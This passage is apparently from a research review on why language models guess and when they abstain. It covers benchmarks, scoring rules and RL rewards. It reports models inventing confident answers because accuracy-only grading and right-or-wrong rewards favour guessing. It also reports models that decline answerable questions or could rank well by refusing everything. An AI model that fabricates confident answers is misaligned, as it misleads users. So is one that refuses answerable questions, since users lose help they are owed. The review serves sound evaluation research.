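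Some of the gain may come from training on similar questions rather than from DPO itself. The Tülu 3 training data include the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and seven of the benchmark's subsets come from CoCoNot's test portion.

The benchmark's definition of abstention is also broad. A response counts as abstention if it asks for clarification, adds a caveat about uncertainty or, for a matter of opinion, sets out several views. For example, the researchers counted it as appropriate abstention when Qwen 2.5 32B named several candidates for the most innovative living inventor and noted that the choice was subjective. Preference tuning could raise abstention recall on such questions by making responses longer and more balanced, without making the model more likely to say "I don't know".

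The training data probably matter more than the method. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B started from the same base model, and both went through instruction tuning and DPO, but recall was 66% for Llama and 53% for Tülu 3 after DPO. That 13-point gap is larger than the gain from the DPO stage.

### Reasoning models and the missing ladder

*AbstentionBench* shows a much larger loss of abstention in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The researchers compared two of these models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill declined 46% of the questions it should have, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 declined 43%, against 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average loss, which the paper gives as 24%, is 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the two models declined 30% and 39% fewer of these questions than the models they were built from.

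Abstention also fell in maths and science, the subjects this training targets. The researchers removed the background information from standard exam problems so that they could not be answered. In one problem, the model had to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall without being given the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 identified the length as missing and tried several possible values, then gave one of the multiple-choice options as its final answer.

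This happened often. When the researchers let the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. They also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but it abstained about as often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Changing the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect.

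These comparisons provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its distilled model by training Llama on the output of a larger reasoning model, and s1.1 was also fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The benchmark directly measures a reinforcement learning stage only in Tülu 3, which showed small losses after RLVR.

Models regained some of the lost abstention when a system prompt told them, among other things, to say "I don't know" if there was too little evidence and to question false assumptions. Abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision, so part of the shortfall is default behavior that instructions can change.

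### When "Unknown" is one of the choices

Post-training can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, call this abstention inflation. In a 2026 revision, they gave three small commercial models logic problems that supply some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

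When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that models may learn the form of abstaining without linking it to real uncertainty.

Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. When they removed the "Unknown" choice and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have known about a third of them, and the other two-thirds of its abstentions would reflect real uncertainty. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems that really had no answer.

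Still, in 40.6% of abstentions, the models' written reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before they answered "Unknown". In the s1.1 failures, by contrast, the reasoning contained doubts but the final answer was definite.

To find out why models choose "Unknown" on answerable problems, Ling and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of choosing "Unknown" on these problems. In the two largest, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, it still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention mostly disappeared.

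They also examined three versions of Olmo 3 7B, a model with openly released checkpoints. They used the model's internal state at each layer to measure how much the extra choice raised the probability of the word "Unknown". The rise was largest in the instruction-tuned version, smaller in the base model and smallest in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction data mix abstentions on questions that have no answer with abstentions on questions that are too hard for the model. The training response is the same in both cases, so a model may learn to give it whenever a problem seems hard.

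This study is often relevant to instruction tuning but provides almost no evidence about preference tuning, because the Olmo comparison included no preference-tuned version and the Gemma comparison treated all training between the base and released models as a single step.

### How far the results reach obscure entities

Ling and colleagues also tested knowledge questions, where the extra choice had very different effects. The table gives results for one of the three models, GPT-5.4-nano, on two sets of logic problems (FLD and FOLIO) and two sets of exam questions (MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and MedQA, from medical licensing exams). The last column covers responses that were neither correct nor abstentions.

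| Test | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Wrong with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (logic) | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 5.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1% | 75.5% | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| MedQA (knowledge) | 82.8% | 79.9% | 2.5% | 17.6% |

On the logic problems, the model gave up many correct answers to avoid wrong ones. On the exam questions, it almost never chose to abstain, although it got about a fifth of them wrong. Questions about obscure entities are more like the exam questions, since both test recall, so models may be more likely to abstain too little on them than too much. The comparison is imperfect because few of the exam questions concern obscure subjects, and each lists four possible answers, which lets a model eliminate unlikely ones.

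The gain from DPO in *AbstentionBench* is also hard to generalize to obscure entities. A question about the 2050 Olympics is recognizably unanswerable because the date is in the future, and a model can learn to decline every question of that type. A question about a minor painter's birthday has the same form as one about Picasso's, so to decline only the first, the model has to take account of which facts it has learned.

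The benchmark's false-premise questions come closest to tests with invented entities. OLMo 7B Instruct gave years of writing, a publication date and publishers in two countries when asked when Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. But catching that error requires knowing that Mark Twain wrote the book, which is a well-known fact. Another of the datasets, ALCUNA, includes fictional species, but its questions come with information about related species and ask whether it is sufficient. None of the three studies tracks a model from base to instruction tuning to preference tuning on PopQA or on questions that simply name an invented person.

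The confidence and abstention results are compatible, because DPO could make a model both better at declining questions with visible flaws and more confident in the birthdays it makes up. On questions about obscure people, the bias that Leng and colleagues measured seems more relevant than the gain in recall, because it affects answers that nobody has checked. But a model can sound more certain without attempting more questions.

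In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, Qwen 3 4B almost never abstained after supervised training on the Tülu 3 mixture, even though that mixture includes CoCoNot's examples of declining. This suggests that learning to decline one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds.

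## Why does accuracy-only grading reward guessing?

When raters can't check an answer, they may score a confident guess higher than an honest "I don't know". Most tests of language models also favor guessing because they report accuracy, which gives an abstention zero, the same score as a wrong answer such as an invented birthday. Kalai and colleagues argued in a 2025 preprint that this scoring helps confident errors persist through post-training. Their 2026 *Nature* version added an experiment with four commercial models. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

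If a model guessed the birthdays of 1,000 people it knew nothing about, it would get about 997 wrong but still earn about three points, while abstaining would earn none.

### Why abstaining never scores best

The formal result covers any test with binary grading, in which each response scores 1 or 0 and every abstention scores 0. The model knows the grading system but not the right answer, and it may hold any beliefs about which answer is right. Let g(r) be the score of response r, and assume that the set of plausible responses is finite. Some response other than an abstention must be correct, so

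Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ Pr[at least one r has g(r) = 1] = 1

The probabilities that each plausible response is correct add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a positive chance of being right. Its expected score equals that chance. An abstention has an expected score of zero, so it is never the best response.

The proof requires that some substantive answer is correct and that the grader gives no credit for abstaining. Accuracy-only tests about real people meet both conditions, however obscure the person, but a test on invented entities that marks abstention as correct does not. Web search doesn't change the result, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

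Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model on the questions alone, then again with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
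| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an instruction to guess, the older o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, so o4-mini's lead came from its willingness to guess. The instruction made GPT-5-mini attempt an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

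### Which benchmarks give credit for abstaining

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, which use ten benchmarks in total, to find out how common this scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each have their own.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
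|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects, multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following explicit writing instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real user chats | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks with fixed answers | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | None |
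| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing reported software faults | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | None |

Even WildBench may score an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains invented facts. Its graders are language models instructed to score responses from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which adds another incentive to guess.

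Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model could answer every question wrong and still be perfectly calibrated, as long as it stated 0% confidence each time.

The survey is small, and it describes leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. HELM has hundreds of evaluations outside its main leaderboard, and some of them accept "I don't know" as a correct answer. More importantly for obscure entities, most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, coding or instruction-following. These scores would encourage models to invent birthdays only if a habit of guessing on those tasks carried over to questions about little-known people. The survey provides no evidence on whether it does.

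### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

Charging for wrong answers removes the automatic advantage of guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right has the expected score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero only when the model's confidence p is greater than t, so the penalty sets how confident a model must be before it should answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) At a confidence of 0.2, answering has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model should abstain. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

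Test designers can write the same rule in other ways. The *Nature* paper's version gives partial credit for abstaining and no negative marks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score in the penalty version by 1 − t. The table shows the three versions for t = 0.75.

| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Expected score of answering at 0.2 confidence | At 0.9 confidence |
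|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2.2 | 0.6 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Rescaled penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.55 | 0.15 |

In every version, the model should abstain at 0.2 and answer at 0.9.

In the 1,000-question example, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether Model A or Model B ranks higher. A got 300 right and 700 wrong, while B got 240 right and 160 wrong and declined the other 600.

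| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0% | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 222 | 222 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −400 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1,800 | −240 | 0 |

Model A ranks first by 60 points when only accuracy counts, but model B ranks first by 480 when each wrong answer loses a point. B could have correctly answered only 60 of the 600 questions it declined, or 10%. The two models therefore tie when the confidence threshold for answering is 10%, and guessing on those questions raises the score only when the threshold is lower.

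With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, even B scores lower than a model that never answers, because B was right on 60% of its attempts and needed more than 75% to score higher.

### What open-rubric evaluations add

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The preprint's examples are India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. In machine learning, the rule of answering only above a confidence threshold goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these precedents in a summary on OpenAI's website. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

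The preprint also proposes telling the model the scoring rule. Exam candidates usually know whether they will lose marks for a wrong answer, but penalties in language-model benchmarks have mostly been applied only during scoring. In an open-rubric evaluation, the prompt states the rule, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. The preprint acknowledges an earlier 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that also put penalties in the prompt.

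Stating the threshold makes comparisons between models fairer. Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the penalty for errors, so if the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can do well at every setting by answering more when the penalty is low and less when it is high.

In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The method kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table gives the average score per question without and then with this consistency check.

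| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | One-point penalty, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

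Under accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty, it raised every score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Without the check, stating the rule also raised all four models' penalised scores, which suggests that they adjusted their behaviour at least somewhat. When the prompt stated the accuracy rule, the check no longer lowered accuracy.

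That last result doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy. When the prompt told a model never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so the small gains in accuracy came from choosing between two attempts.

Accuracy can also understate how many questions a model could answer correctly when it declines many of them. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points below GPT-5. Subtracting the penalised scores from the accuracy scores shows that Claude got about 30% of questions wrong and declined about a third, while GPT-5 got about 44% wrong and declined about 7%. When told to guess, Claude came within 4 points of GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues caution that they used default settings and did not design the experiment as a controlled comparison of models.

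### Do benchmark scores cause models to guess?

Leaderboard scores are not training rewards, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the influence is indirect. Developers use scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so over many choices they favour whatever scores well. This gives them a reason not to adopt a method that makes a model more honest but lowers its headline accuracy.

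This is plausible, but neither version of the paper measures it. Testing it would require records of which candidate models developers rejected and why, or an experiment in which teams choose between models under different scoring rules. The proof identifies the behaviour that scores best, but it doesn't show that developers train for that behaviour or that models learn it.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model abstained on most SimpleQA questions and scored below o4-mini on accuracy. This is some evidence that accuracy-only scoring doesn't decide every release, though it can still put pressure on developers.

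The incentive to guess also exists in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that standard RLVR rewards abstention no more than a wrong answer. This incentive would remain even if every public leaderboard changed its scoring.

Another objection is that models make some errors on subjects they know about. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks the model to choose. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models saw only the two names as options. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

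The paper attributes these errors to frequent associations in the pretraining text that override the decisive fact. If so, a model could choose a well-documented scientist over an obscure one even if it had learned enough to tell them apart. A penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model also had low confidence in its choice. ScientistQA can't test that, because the model must choose one of the two scientists. The finding therefore adds a second cause of errors but doesn't refute the argument about guessing.

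### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Open rubrics can reward good judgment only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. According to the OpenAI summary, making the estimate can be easy even for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to work out how confident to be in its answer. Models often have similarly partial knowledge of obscure entities. For example, a model may have learned a person's profession and country but not their birthday.

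In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. The prompts set this penalty between 0.1 and 100 points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

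Across this range, the models barely changed how often they abstained or their stated confidence. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, keeping only answers with high enough stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models compared. GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

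Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but don't act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam only partly support this. Even after the researchers applied the threshold, all ten models scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so the models' stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. On these questions, the models both misjudged their chances of being right and failed to act on the judgments they had.

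*Honesty over Accuracy* found the same lack of response in 11 frontier models tested on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA. The prompts told the models to maximize their expected score and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Abstention stayed near zero at every penalty.

These results seem to conflict with the *Nature* experiment, in which the four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.9. The type of question may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, while GPQA and GSM8K test reasoning, and GPQA lists possible answers. The instructions also differed, since the *Nature* prompts stated the confidence threshold, while the other two studies gave models the penalty and largely left them to work out the threshold. In a small side test, Kalai and colleagues tried prompts that described error penalties and report similar performance.

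Even the models in the *Nature* experiment answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### When more abstention is only a response to wording

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the same kind of prompt on small open models and separated two easily confused changes, the stated threshold and an extra line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The 12 checkpoints came from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three post-training stages (instruction tuning, preference tuning and the final release). Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia set, and half from PopQA, with equal numbers from each tenth of PopQA's popularity range.

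With the original wording and a threshold of 0.75, every checkpoint scored below zero. On a 500-question subset, adding the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Under the rule, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it had little effect with the extra line (−0.8 points) and lowered abstention by 5.5 points without it. Some checkpoints declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one. In the worst case, 40% of a checkpoint's questions had decisions that no consistent use of the rule could produce.

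Lack of self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with a threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. A much more gradual response centered on the right thresholds would score 0.22.

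Model size may affect how models respond to a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues found some response in large commercial models, whereas Moon's main results concern models of at most 8 billion parameters. On questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, Moon's four final checkpoints also scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at 0.9. Larger models don't follow thresholds reliably either. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

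Moon also moved the decision whether to answer outside the model. In a fresh chat, each model judged whether its answer was correct, and Moon used questions with known answers to turn that judgment into a probability. A separate rule then kept the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of questions answered. When Moon fitted the method to the test questions themselves, it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When Moon fitted it to TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it did worse than the line at 0.75. A confidence scale fitted to general trivia may therefore not suit a set with many obscure subjects, where developers would most need it.

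### Blanket refusal and ordinary questions

A high penalty for wrong answers can also give a useless model a good score. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that declines everything scores 0 on the penalty scale, or 0.75 if abstaining earns credit. That score beats all 12 of Moon's checkpoints under the original wording, and all four commercial models without the consistency check. On a leaderboard with one severe penalty, a model could rank well by refusing every question about an obscure entity, including those it could answer.

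Testing at several thresholds penalizes a model for refusing every question. At a threshold of zero, the prompt tells the model always to answer, so a model that still refuses gets an accuracy of zero. Kalai and colleagues recommend comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds. The abstention rate alone is not enough, because in Moon's results one added line produced near-blanket refusal that barely changed with the threshold. Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

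High thresholds also narrow the score gap between good models and cautious ones. If abstaining earns 0.9, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1, only 0.1 more than a model that always abstains.

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that an open rubric differs from ordinary use, since people rarely include a confidence threshold when they ask about a minor painter. A model could follow stated thresholds well and still guess when the prompt doesn't mention one. Tests with hidden rules and suitable penalties would come closer to measuring whether a model can judge for itself how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, whereas an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. They also note that grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess",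 which a person might find more useful than a bare date or a refusal.

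## How does the reward in reinforcement learning change abstention?

The reward in reinforcement learning changes a model's weights directly, whereas benchmark scores influence a model only through its developers' choices. Standard RLVR gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other response, including "I don't know", as in the accuracy-only scoring of most benchmarks. In *AbstentionBench*, the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 lowered abstention recall by only one or two points. Researchers who trained models purely on maths problems found much larger drops, and several teams have since changed the reward so that "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer.

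### How GRPO scores an abstention

Most of these teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a model's responses with one another. For each question the model writes a group of responses, a checker gives each one a reward, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Because the advantage formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the spread, rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

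Suppose a model writes four responses to a question about a minor painter's birthday. One is correct, one is an abstention and two give wrong dates.

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong date | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Another wrong date | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

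With the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention has the same negative advantage as the two errors, so the model learns to abstain less. The ternary reward scores the abstention higher than the errors and, in this group, higher than the average.

The two rewards differ even more when no response in the group is correct. The right-or-wrong reward then gives every response 0, so the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention can therefore have a negative advantage under this reward but never a positive one. Under a ternary reward, an abstention alongside three wrong dates has an advantage of +1.73.

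*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in the training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the ternary reward kept it at a substantial level. Under the ternary reward, abstention became steadily more common in groups with no correct response and rarer in groups with at least one. Wei and colleagues call the latter groups "anti-abstention", which is not quite accurate. Abstention still has a positive advantage in such a group when the wrong answers outweigh the right ones, as in the table, where one response is correct.

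### The confidence threshold

A penalty in training sets a confidence threshold in the same way as a penalty in a test. If a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to

p > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 10, for example, gives a threshold of about 91%.

GRPO can apply the rule without the model reporting its confidence. If a group contains c correct answers, w wrong ones and some abstentions, its total reward is c − λw. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the group average when c is less than λw, or equivalently when c/(c + w), the share of attempts that were right, is below λ/(1 + λ). Because the group is a small sample of the model's responses, this share estimates the model's chance of being right.

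If abstaining earns a reward of its own, a, the rule becomes

p > (a + λ)/(1 + λ)

Published methods choose very different values for the abstention reward a and the error penalty λ. *TruthRL* sets a to 0 and λ to 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps a at 0 and varies λ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixes λ at 1 and varies a. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets a to 0.1 and does not penalize errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives abstention the same reward as a correct answer.

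| Training reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer only above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Jha and colleagues, lowest reward for abstaining on medical questions | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Jha and colleagues, highest reward for abstaining on medical questions | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
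| *Honesty over Accuracy*, λ = 10 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 91% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last column gives the best behaviour for a model that can judge its own chances. Real training runs may end far from it.

### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much abstention a right-or-wrong reward can remove. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but abstentions and wrong answers still both earned 0. After training, the models refused less often on questions they should have declined, and in some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax.

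To build a remedy, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. One original problem describes a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, gives the average after one number is erased, and asks for that number. The rewritten version leaves out where the list starts. Given this version, a model trained with the standard reward assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and judged 87% of them properly unanswerable.

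The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, then the result with this mixture. The first three columns of results show refusal rates, and the last shows accuracy on 40 solvable problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | SelfAware | Rewritten competition problems | AMC accuracy |
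|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models recovered most of their ability to decline, but the smallest recovered hardly any of it and still lost 10 points on the AMC problems. On four other sets of solvable problems, no model lost more than 5 points.

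Nearly all of these questions are mathematical. The exceptions come from SelfAware, which contains questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. None of them tests whether a model knows an obscure fact. A model can notice that a number is missing by reading a question carefully, but careful reading can't show it whether it remembers a fact.

The reward also leaves the incentive to guess in place on questions that have an answer. There, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an error. The unanswerable problems make abstention worthwhile on such a question only if the model can't tell which kind it is facing. If a share u of the training questions is unanswerable, a model that can't tell expects to earn u by abstaining and (1 − u)p by answering, where p is its chance of being right if an answer exists. It should therefore abstain only when

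p < u/(1 − u)

If 10% of the questions are unanswerable, the limit is about an 11% chance of being correct. A guess at a painter's birthday is far less likely than that to be correct, but a guess at the painter's nationality might not be.

### Right-or-wrong and ternary rewards on factual questions

Wei and colleagues tested the two rewards on factual questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the CRAG question set, then tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. Most Natural Questions items need a single fact, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. The table gives Llama's results without documents, when it could use only the knowledge stored in its weights. Each cell lists the percentages of correct, wrong and declined questions. The declined percentage is 100 minus the other two.

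| Test set | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9 | 47.4 / 52.6 / 0 | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 / 12.1 | 40.2 / 59.8 / 0 | 33.2 / 18.9 / 47.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 / 24.8 | 16.4 / 83.6 / 0 | 8.2 / 16.0 / 75.8 |
| Average | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

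The right-or-wrong reward made Llama more accurate on every set and eliminated abstention. On average, the resulting model answered 5.7 percentage points more questions correctly than the ternary version, and 42.8 points more incorrectly. If the two versions have the same factual knowledge, only about 12% of the extra answers were correct. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering increases the expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so declining most of those questions was the better choice for the ternary model.

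Qwen lost more accuracy with the ternary reward, averaging 18.6% compared with 28.6% with the right-or-wrong reward, although its wrong answers also fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. On MuSiQue, the ternary version declined 91% of questions and answered 3.6% correctly, compared with 13.2% for the right-or-wrong version.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, testing Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

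| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, because it produces the highest value for the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure scores responses the same way as the reward of 0, so the result was nearly guaranteed. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much errors harm the people who use the model.

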